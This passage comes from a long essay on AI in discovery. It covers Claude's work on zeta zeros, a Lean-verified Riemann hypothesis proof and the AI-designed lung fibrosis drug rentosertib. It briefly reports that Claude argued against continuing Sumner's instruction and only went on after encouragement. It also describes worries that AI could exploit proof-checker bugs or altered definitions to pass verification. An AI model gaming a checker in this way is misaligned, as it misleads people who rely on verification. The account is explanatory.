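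At least 225 of the eigenvalues must be positive, because the shortest list that meets both conditions is 225 copies of 4/3. Each zero on the line can supply at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and the two zeros in a pair can supply at most one between them. With more than 75 pairs, the 300 zeros could not supply 225 positive eigenvalues. So there are at most 75 pairs, and at least 150 of the 300 zeros are on the line, which gives the first result of one half.

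The subagent that reached two thirds also used the sizes of the eigenvalues. An ordinary zero on the line adds at most 1 to the total, which rules out the list in which every eigenvalue is 4/3. The worst remaining case has 200 zeros on the line, each with an eigenvalue of 1, and 50 pairs, each with an eigenvalue of 2. These eigenvalues also add up to 300, and their squares add up to 400. So at least 200 of the 300 zeros are on the line. A better choice of the functions used to build the matrix then raised the proportion from 66.7% to 67.2%.

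The proof gives a lower bound on the share and leaves the other third of the zeros undecided. Even a lower bound of 100% would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a sparse set of exceptions would not change the percentage. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said there was no path from these methods to the hypothesis. He also said the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

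Much of the material was already in print. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery showed that at least two thirds of the zeros occur only once, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Several later authors showed that the part of his calculation that deals with primes doesn't need that assumption. Two of them, Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya, identified the step that still needed it and asked what would follow if someone could do without it there. Claude did so using linear algebra, starting from an observation about negative eigenvalues that Enrico Bombieri had published in 2000.

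### Who checked it

According to Claude's revised paper, two mathematicians at Anthropic, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, studied the argument, rederived it independently, and take responsibility for how it was presented. Conrey and Goldston, who had both spent decades on the problem, read the manuscript at short notice. Claude also worked with Eric Easley, also at Anthropic, to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and the proof passed the check.

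Within a month, an outside number theorist, Youness Lamzouri, declared the result correct and published a shorter, stronger proof, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *突发！Claude黎曼猜想最大突破，已被人类数学家验证* (2026). Another AI system, AxiomProver, put Lamzouri's version into Lean within hours. The same report describes Claude's own proof as obscure and hard to grasp, so Lamzouri contributed more than a check of the result.

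### Did Claude need a motive to start?

Sumner chose the hypothesis, restarted the work after 650 failures, and set the target of two thirds. Claude would not have started without a person prompting it, so the objection is accurate on this point.

Whether the objection counts against machines depends on whether a prompt is a motive. If a motive is whatever makes someone pursue one goal and not another, then Sumner's message was one, as a manager's request is for an engineer. Many human inventors also work to meet someone else's want. In Petroski's own example, Drew invented the tape in response to the painters' annoyance. A program that reads customer complaints could also start from other people's annoyance.

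Fry is a harder case for defenders of machines, because nobody had complained about loose bookmarks. Dürer's 1526 etching of Erasmus shows scraps of paper marking the pages of a book, so readers had put up with them for four and a half centuries. 3M's marketing people were unenthusiastic about the notes, which Petroski describes as having met "an unperceived need". A machine that relied on written complaints would have missed this need. To find it, the machine would have had to use hymnals, or at least watch people use them and notice what went wrong.

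Unlike a prompt, a want also outlasts the task. Four minutes after asking for two thirds, Sumner typed a reminder that solving the whole hypothesis was still the plan. Anthropic's transcripts show Claude pursuing goals for hours at a time, but each goal derived from something Sumner had asked for.

### Persistence

The evidence here is mixed. In its first reply of the second session, Claude argued against continuing in the way Sumner wanted, and it started the broad search only after another push. Anthropic thinks the encouragement, mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", helped Claude get past its initial scepticism. The company used similar encouragement in the prompt that led Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem in mathematics. But it reports no run of the zeta task without encouragement, so readers can't tell from the published account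 how much the messages mattered.

Claude's reluctance does not look much like a lack of caring, though. It gave good reasons for hesitating, and neither session produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned from its training data that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. If so, Claude hesitated because of an outdated estimate of its chances, which can also happen to a discouraged graduate student.

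The messages also contained no mathematics. A few lines of code could send "keep going" every hour. Sumner's real contribution to persistence was deciding that another day and a half of computing was worth paying for, which that code couldn't do.

In the second session, Claude's subagents kept working through failure without human help. The one that found the half had just established that its assignment was hopeless, and it could correctly have reported that and stopped. The one that found two thirds stopped only when a technical error cut it off, and Claude's main session restarted it seven and a half minutes later.

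This record is awkward for Noë's idea that thinking means resisting, because Claude refused an instruction, explained why, and set a condition for continuing. Noë could reply that Claude learned to write such refusals from people who really do resist, and that no concern lies behind them. A transcript cannot show whether he would be right. But if resistance makes thinking productive, Claude's resistance did so here, since the same habit of doubt led it to send its best result to hostile reviewers. Noë's claim that computers make no new games holds up better, because Claude answered a question in number theory that Goldston and Suriajaya had already asked.

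### Knowing what matters

Claude made many choices about what was worth doing. On 3 August it proposed seven directions, picked four to pursue and called the other three softer. When the figure of one half appeared, Claude immediately compared it with the record of 41.6% and assigned several reviewers to it. Most other lines of work got no such attention. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

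It is a little unclear how far Claude strayed from its instructions. Its paper describes the discovery as an accident on a line of work "not aimed at proportions of zeros at all", but the transcripts show slightly more purpose. Claude had asked the subagent for, among other things, a new way to prove Selberg's theorem, which is about the share of zeros on the line. So the subagent found an unexpected route to a goal that Claude had named, and Sumner had named neither the route nor the goal.

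However, Claude's standards for what matters came from mathematicians. It treated the share of zeros as important because people had spent 80 years trying to raise it. Most mathematicians also learn what matters from other mathematicians, so this doesn't sharply separate Claude from them. But the result leaves open whether a machine could identify an important question that nobody had yet treated as important. Researchers call skill at judging which questions deserve effort "research taste", and they have begun to measure it in AI systems.

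### Does the wanting have to be felt?

Boden could accept everything in the transcripts and reply that Claude still didn't care about the zeta function. That may be true, but two bloggers who answered her essay thought it proved less than she wanted. *meh bots* (2018) agrees that no current computer has anything like human motivation, but finds no convincing account of why computers could never have it. *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) asks what would happen if someone gave an AI something with all the same practical consequences as emotions.

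For the question of who does the inventing, a motive matters only for its practical effects. Fry's irritation contributed to the Post-it note because it made him notice a fault, remember the glue and keep working on the problem for a year and a half. Anything else with those effects would have produced the same note. Miessler (2026), in *The Main Path to Truly Creative AI*, doubts that anything else would work as well. He argues that evolution gave people felt drives because they are so effective at producing creativity, and that AI may reach a limit without them. The zeta result is evidence against such a limit in mathematics, given Maynard's view that it contained a real idea. It is weaker evidence about products like the Post-it note, whose inventors have to know what it is like to use them.

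### Giving a machine curiosity

Computer scientists have also tried to build the missing motive. Since 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on programs that reward themselves for learning, so that they look for problems without waiting for a request. The reward is the amount by which the program's latest learning step improved its grasp of what it has seen:

reward = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h)

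Here h is everything the program has observed so far. C is the number of bits (zeros and ones) it needs to store those observations, using what it knows. If the program discovers a pattern, it can store the same observations in fewer bits, and the reduction is its reward.

Suppose a program can look at any of three screens, and each has shown it 1,000 binary digits. In round numbers, its rewards might be:

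| Screen | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros, as the program already knew | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A repeating pattern it had not noticed | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |

The program gets no reward for watching what it has already learned or what nobody could learn, so it goes to the third screen. Once it has learned the pattern there, that reward also drops to zero and it moves on, much as a bored person would. Schmidhuber's earliest version rewarded a program for its prediction errors, which would have kept it watching the coin tosses forever.

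Such a program has a motive to start and a reason to continue as long as it makes progress. It also has a crude sense of what is interesting, but not of what is useful, so in Drew's body shop it might have found the pattern of the floor tiles as rewarding as the paint problem. Anthropic's account of the zeta result does not mention any such reward during the two sessions, so the case is not evidence that artificial curiosity produces theorems.

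The usual reply, that the curiosity belongs to the designer who chose the reward, is a weak argument that the machine has no motive. Nobody chooses to find a falling bookmark annoying. Fry's irritations came from evolution and upbringing, but they were still his. Schmidhuber's formula also doesn't specify a subject, and its designer could not list in advance the questions a program would pursue with it.

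The rejoinder is much stronger as an argument about who is in charge. Unlike evolution, a company that writes a reward has plans, and it can quickly change the reward if it dislikes the results. A curious machine might then choose each problem itself while people still decided what sort of problem it would like. People would have less control than Sumner, who could redirect the work with three words, but they would still have a good deal.

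### Who took the five steps

For a theorem, putting the result to use mostly means that other mathematicians build on it. With that reading, the work divides as follows.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Sumner chose the Riemann hypothesis and later the target of two thirds. Claude chose the lines of attack, including the one that led to the share of zeros. |
| Having the idea | Claude, using published work by Montgomery, Bombieri, Goldston, Suriajaya and others. |
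| Testing it | Claude's subagents, with numerical checks on known zeros and trials on functions that break Riemann's rule. |
| Checking the result | Claude's reviewers, then Furman, Alpöge, Conrey, Goldston and Lamzouri. Lean checked the formal version, which Claude wrote with Easley. |
| Putting it to use | Lamzouri, who found a shorter route to a stronger theorem. |

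## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and who understands it

In August, Claude showed that at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, one of the Anthropic mathematicians who had studied that result, announced a proof that every zero that matters for the primes lies there. He found it with an unreleased version of Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. Mathematicians ran the code through checking programs, and by the next day they were confident that the hypothesis was true, though nobody could yet explain why.

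### What the proof settles about primes

Primes become rarer as numbers grow, roughly as if each whole number x had a 1 in ln x chance of being prime, where ln x is the natural logarithm of x. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses this picture to explain the hypothesis in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The hypothesis means that the true count of primes up to n differs from the estimate by little more than the error expected from chance, which is about √n. Adding up the chances for every number up to a million gives about 78,630 primes. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130, well within √1,000,000, or 1,000. If there had been a zero off the line, say with a real part of ¾, the estimate for primes up to a trillion could have been off by around a billion instead of around a million.

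Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". Those results now hold without that condition. Alpöge's code also proves the matching statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

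### Who did what, in Alpöge's account

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean* (Maier, 2026) summarises Alpöge's four-page note describing the work. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler, related hypothesis about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov wanted to show that such an equation can't have too many solutions. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting a tenfold zero as ten. So if every solution of the equation is a tenfold zero of that polynomial, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

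A repeated zero has no obvious counterpart among ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for getting around this, which was to imitate the repetition with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into one with another kind.

Alpöge contributed mostly by directing the search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he had been drawn to the problem since his student days, and he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. The note gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November and includes the admission that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which McBurnett (2026) quotes in *After the heroes*. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude had drafted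 a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it.

A four-page note is much weaker evidence than the transcripts of the August sessions. Alpöge also had reasons to claim either too much credit or too little, since a mathematician gains by claiming ideas and his employer, which had gone public the day before, gains when Claude gets the credit.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge was essential, because current AI could not have done it alone and a brilliant mathematician drove the process for months. The record supports the claim that Alpöge guided the work. It can't show that the proof needed him, because nobody has reported an attempt of the same size without an expert. OpenAI's models had produced more than 370 results in October, most from a single prompt,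 but none was as hard as this one.

### How people checked 17 million lines in a day

Nobody tried to read the code, because it was too long and had no explanatory comments. Volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Someone who read one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than three years to finish.

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask of any AI-written proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

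1. **Is the formal statement the right one?** Experts had already vetted it, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A paper from the previous year, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), describes the project that put it there. In words, it reads: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians had always set aside, and at 1 the function has no finite value.
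2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** An author could cheat by changing a definition. If "prime" secretly meant "equal to 2", Lean would happily accept a proof that every prime is even. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched what Alpöge's code proves.
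4. **Is every step valid?** Lean's kernel, a small program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic, accepted the proof. So did several kernels that other people had written in different programming languages.

The log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Sutherland finished compiling all the files on the day of the announcement. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted the exported proof that evening after 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took three and a quarter minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The kernels are ordinary programs that anyone can rerun, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's judgment of its own work.

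Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, began a sort of sabbatical in July but spent part of the summer building con-leche, a proof checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. As Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people had begun to wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner had never seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to.

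### What a Lean check leaves open

The theorem could be false only if the formal statement were wrong or the same false proof had passed every kernel. Neither is a serious worry here. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean's kernel once allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he wants Lean's developers to fix the remaining weaknesses urgently. He also said on the day of the announcement that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had.

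A successful check applies only to the code, however. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the proof about fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September. They found that the Lean version did not match the written argument published with it, so the check left the written argument untested. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written argument, but if anyone now writes an explanation of his proof, it may not match the code either.

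A check also doesn't show why the theorem holds. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### A proof 58 times shorter

People started on that at once, nearly all of them with AI. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines, about 58 times shorter than the original, with a reading guide. They also produced a compact edition of about 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, checked the compact edition the next day and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that six kernels accepted it.

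Rubinstein also directed Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini in writing a 265-page guide to the proof. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore follow the argument from the inequality to the hypothesis but must still rely on the Lean code for the hardest part. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account, drafted by Claude, that likewise lists the steps it leaves unproved.

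Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to prove a new result about whole families of number fields, which are number systems larger than the fractions. That result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet fully translated into Lean.

The same tools could also show that a proof was wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the hypothesis without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 false statements and an essential step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself, which made the argument circular.

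### Is an answer enough?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that people have celebrated too soon. They first made this argument in *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), after OpenAI's September announcement. They distinguish a *logical* proof, a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to come together, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. Now a machine can produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede call such a proof an answer and not a solution, and compare it with "42", a computer's answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

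In a later essay, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, because any mathematician can, in principle, go through the argument alone.

The comparison with 42 is unfair because nobody can do anything with 42, whereas number theorists have spent a century working out what follows from the Riemann hypothesis and can use it immediately. Readers don't have to trust Alpöge either, because anyone with a large enough computer can follow Sutherland's instructions and repeat the check of the Lean proof in minutes. They do have to trust the checking program, but it fails less often than the concentration of someone working through a long written proof. De Toffoli and Duede themselves give examples of insightful arguments that delayed mathematicians because the proofs were incomplete.

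Their view of what mathematicians want is better supported. Checking the proof won't explain *why* the zeros lie on the line. But the events of late November suggest that an answer can be an early stage of a solution. The unreadable proof gave Sernau something to shorten and Rubinstein something to explain. Alpöge seems to agree that the work is unfinished. He expects the proof to be massively simplified, and thinks its length shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

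### What happens when proofs are plentiful

The Riemann hypothesis was one of several famous problems that AI helped to settle in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede recount that in May AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. On 8 September OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth flow breaks down. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof. Before Alpöge's announcement, AI had also proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, that every zero that matters for the primes lies within 3/8 of the critical line. Aaronson points out that this version already had most of the full hypothesis's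 implications for number theory.

Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, had argued in a public lecture that summer, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, that mathematicians were moving from an era of proof scarcity to one of proof abundance. Their journals and prizes rewarded whoever proved a theorem first, and he wanted more of that credit to go to people who explain, referee and improve proofs. McBurnett quotes him as saying that the most valuable part of the process comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written on the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026) ranked that day's three results by how far people had digested them and placed the Riemann proof last.

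In a Mastodon post about Navier–Stokes, Tao (2026) also worried that a mostly AI-generated first solution could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. He explained that the problem has little direct use, since engineers already simulate fluids well, and that its value lies in the ideas people would develop while solving it.

Mathematicians have already seen many results released without enough explanation. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and to credit earlier work, and that OpenAI ignored this duty when it released its October results in 719 PDFs.

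AI has begun to explain proofs as well, which is a difficulty for Tao. Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote Rubinstein's guide, and Claude helped shorten the proof. If AI can explain proofs as easily as it produces them, shifting credit from proof to explanation will protect human mathematicians only briefly. Tao can reply that AI explains badly. He has called its record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because it dwells on trivial points and rushes through the interesting ones. His criticism is of the models of 2026 and may not apply to later ones.

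The first few weeks after the Riemann proof are mildly encouraging about contamination, because Axiom found a further use for the method before most number theorists had learned it. That doesn't settle whether people would have developed richer ideas if they had spent another thirty years on the problem themselves, and nobody can now test this.

### What people might keep

Pavel Etingof, a mathematician at MIT, and his colleague Slava Gerovitch go further than Tao in *Mathematics of the Future*, an essay that McBurnett quotes at length. They expect mathematicians to stop competing to own theorems. They compare theorems to gold in a city that uses it as money. If strangers arrive who can make gold from anything, it soon stops working as a currency. In their view, people would keep "intellectual agency", which includes deep understanding, judgement and stewardship of a shared mathematical culture.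 Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says he held his views before he took the job.

Etingof and Gerovitch's list of what people will keep looks a lot like a list of what AI did least well in 2026. It is already doubtful that judgement belongs on it, since Claude chose which lines of attack to pursue during the August work and in the autumn supplied the idea that Alpöge regarded as decisive. They also expect AI to help people find new questions, but they need some reason to think that it won't come to find them without people.

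Stewardship is different, because people can keep it even if machines become better at it. A mathematical community can decide for itself what it values and teaches, just as people still play chess, and in that sense Etingof and Gerovitch may be right however able AI becomes. Many mathematicians seem to find the prospect bearable. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) describes reactions on mathematics blogs as generally positive and encouraging, even though everyone expects their daily work to change. But this reassurance does not extend to technology. A battery company has no shared culture of design to preserve for its own sake, and if a machine can evaluate designs better than its engineers can, its competitors will use the machine.

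### How far mathematics stands for technology

Mathematics is close to the best possible case for AI. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, and con-leche checked the finished proof in just over three minutes. When checking is that fast, an AI can try an enormous number of arguments and discard the bad ones without waiting for a person or a laboratory, whereas a drug trial takes years no matter who designed the drug. In the idea production function, λ can stay high because extra researchers do not have to wait for the same experiment.

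The goal was also unusually clear. People had written the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before Alpöge and Claude began, and the whole definition fits in a few lines. Nobody can define a safe medicine that exactly in a few lines of code. Engineers can state part of what they want from a bridge or a battery, but they learn much of the rest from failures.

Some technology does resemble mathematics. Programmers can state precisely what certain software must never do, then prove that it never does it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. That extrapolation is reasonable for tests that run inside a computer, but much weaker for other tests.

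But a lack of understanding may matter less in technology than in mathematics. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A patient with a headache wants what De Toffoli and Duede call an answer and can do without what they call a solution. Engineers are less comfortable with machines they don't understand, because a machine, unlike a theorem, can break and need repair.

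The proof itself has not changed any technology so far. For example, it does not help anyone break RSA, a widely used encryption method that relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. The proof gives a better estimate of how many primes there are below a given number, but breaking RSA requires finding the two particular primes that were multiplied together.

### Who took the five steps

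| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge, from a list of famous problems that mathematicians had agreed on long before. He also steered the search. |
| Having the idea | Alpöge and Claude together. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. |
| Testing it | Mostly Claude, to judge by Alpöge's account of the final weeks, by working the argument out in full and in Lean. |
| Checking the result | Lean's kernel and several independent ones. Sutherland, Rubinstein and many volunteers ran them, some with Claude Code, and human experts had vetted the statement. |
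| Putting it to use | Sernau, Rubinstein, Axiom and others, nearly all working with AI, and the number theorists whose results had depended on the hypothesis. |

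## A drug found with AI and the time that physical tests take

A computer can check even a very long proof in minutes, but testing a medicine takes much longer because doctors have to give it to patients and wait for the results. Rentosertib is a drug for a lung disease, and AI systems proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, started the work in 2019, and in late 2026 doctors still do not know whether the drug works.

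The disease is idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) put median survival without treatment at two to three years. Most of them work for Insilico, and their paper covers the project from the first data analysis to the first human trials. In 2019 doctors had two drugs for the disease, nintedanib and pirfenidone, which slow the loss of lung function but do not reverse it.

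### How the software ranked the target

A drug's target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug acts on. A company that picks the wrong target may not find out until years later, when patients fail to improve.

Insilico's program PandaOmics starts with measurements from patients' tissue, such as which genes are more active in scarred lungs than in healthy ones. It adds maps of how proteins interact, and the text of scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. Several models each rank genes using part of this material, and the program combines their scores.

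Insilico's scientists tested the method by training the models on data published before a certain date and checking whether the models could predict which targets drug companies took up afterwards. This shows that the models can predict the industry's choices. But the industry often backs targets that fail, so the models could pass the test partly by predicting which targets would become fashionable.

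For lung fibrosis, the scientists restricted the search to kinases (proteins that switch other proteins on and off) and related receptors. They also filtered for targets that were new to the disease and that a small molecule could block. Insilico Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Drug Discovery* reports that this left 20 targets worth testing, with a kinase called TNIK ranked first.

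Nobody had tried to treat the disease by blocking TNIK, but cancer researchers had already made molecules that block the protein and had worked out the shape of the part where they bind. One group had reported that such a molecule held back a change in lung cancer cells that is linked to scarring. PandaOmics combined facts that were mostly already published, much as Claude did for its result on the zeta function.

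### How software and chemists made the molecule

A kinase has a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and a drug can disable the kinase by occupying that pocket. But hundreds of kinases have similar pockets, so Insilico's scientists used a second program, Chemistry42, to look for molecules that would bind to one point at the pocket's edge and also fill a cavity behind it. The cavity varies more between kinases than the pocket does, so a molecule that fits it is less likely to block the wrong ones.

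Chemistry42 ran 30 generative models at once. Each proposed structures, scored them and shared the scores, so a promising feature found by one model could influence the rest. The law firm Steptoe quotes Insilico's general counsel, Joanna Wang, as writing that choosing among the varied candidates they produced "required significant human expertise". Wang has a reason to stress this, because American law accepts only people as inventors and the company's two patents on the drug name only people. But the settings in the scientific paper also show that people narrowed the search a good deal before it began.

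Chemists then made and tested the selected compounds. The first batches blocked TNIK at very low concentrations, but liver extracts broke them down quickly and they hardly dissolved in water. More rounds of design and testing led to rentosertib. Among 430 kinases tested, it blocked TNIK most strongly. In mice with artificially scarred lungs, two weeks of treatment cut the scarred area by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than three-quarters at higher doses.

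All this took about 18 months from the ranking of the target to the choice of a final candidate.

### What happened in patients

Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe. In New Zealand, 78 healthy volunteers took part in one, and their side effects were mild. Phase 2 trials look for a first sign that the drug helps patients.

Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College Hospital and colleagues published the phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. At 22 sites in China, 71 patients took either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks, without knowing which. About half also took one of the two older drugs. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives these figures for side effects:

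| Group | Patients | Share with any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group that took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference after 12 weeks was about 119 ml, which would be remarkable in a disease where treatment normally only slows the decline.

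But the groups were very small. Combining the two margins of error gives a range for the true difference of roughly −10 to +250 ml, which narrowly includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. The figure also comes from the best of three dose groups, which makes a lucky result more likely. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that for two patients, one of them on placebo, the readings at screening and at the start of treatment differed by more than 600 ml. In a group of 17, a 600 ml error in one patient's reading would shift the average by about 35 ml. The researchers therefore also ran the analysis without those two patients.

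Serious adverse events were most common at the dose that seemed to help most, affecting 7 of 18 patients, compared with 3 of 17 on placebo. Those counts don't show how many the drug caused, since people with this disease often fall seriously ill anyway. However, liver damage and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often made patients stop treatment. The lead hospital's announcement, PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, is generous in describing both safety and efficacy as favourable. A 12-week trial is also too short to show whether patients live longer.

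### The drug's stage in late 2026

Rentosertib is now in phase 3, the large final trial that regulators usually want before they approve a drug. Drug Target Review describes a plan for 320 patients across China, with 52 weeks of treatment, and notes that no regulator has approved the drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*, a review that cites the trial's public registry entry (NCT07687459), advises caution until there are formal results.

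Boehringer Ingelheim tested another new drug for the disease, nerandomilast, on 1,177 patients for 52 weeks. AJMC (2025) reports that patients on the higher dose lost 68.8 ml less lung capacity than those on placebo. A trial needs fewer patients to detect a larger effect, so 320 may be enough if rentosertib really adds 119 ml. If its true effect is closer to nerandomilast's, a trial of that size might not detect it.

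### Which stages AI shortened

| Stage | Dates | Length | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate molecule | 2019 to early 2021 | About 18 months | Probably. Insilico gives the usual time as 2.5 to 4 years. |
| Preparation for the first human dose | Early 2021 to November 2021 | 9 months | No clear sign |
| Phase 1 in New Zealand | February to November 2022 | 9 months | No |
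| Phase 2a in China | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months | No |
| Analysis and preparation for phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months | No |
| Phase 3 | From September 2026 | 52 weeks per patient, plus time to enrol them | No |

On Insilico's comparison, AI saved between one year and two and a half. The drug has taken seven years so far.

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to get from first idea to pharmacy, and discovery takes three of them. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take nine years. Even a much more capable AI could not save more time unless it also shortened those nine years.

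Real drugs fit this picture fairly well. In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, Abbas Kazimi (2026), who runs Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug company that uses AI throughout its discovery work, says that discovery takes only the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more. The median length of clinical development was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), then 10 in 2025, according to the data company IQVIA (2026). The spread of AI through drug discovery has therefore not yet made trials lastingly shorter.

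Only part of that time is spent waiting for the body to respond. The gap between rentosertib's last phase 2a patient and its first phase 3 patient was nearly twice as long as the phase 2a trial itself. IQVIA lists such gaps and slow enrolment among the main causes of delay in drug development. Enrolment took a median of more than 16 months in 2025. Better planning and faster paperwork, which AI may well help with, could shorten both the gaps and enrolment, but the 52 weeks of treatment are much harder to cut.

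### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly gave a general reason to expect this pattern. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argued that nobody, however clever, could work out how the human body functions by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the papers do not contain enough data. Someone has to run experiments, which produce contradictory results and so lead to more experiments, and thinking cannot speed up the slow metabolism of cells. Kelly claimed that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

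The claim about physicists goes too far, because PandaOmics found a plausible new treatment largely in data that other people had already collected. But rentosertib was only a guess until someone gave it to mice and then to patients, so Kelly's main point still holds. He accepts that AI will speed up discovery considerably, partly by asking questions that no person would ask, but he denies that the results could be instant.

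### Running fewer tests

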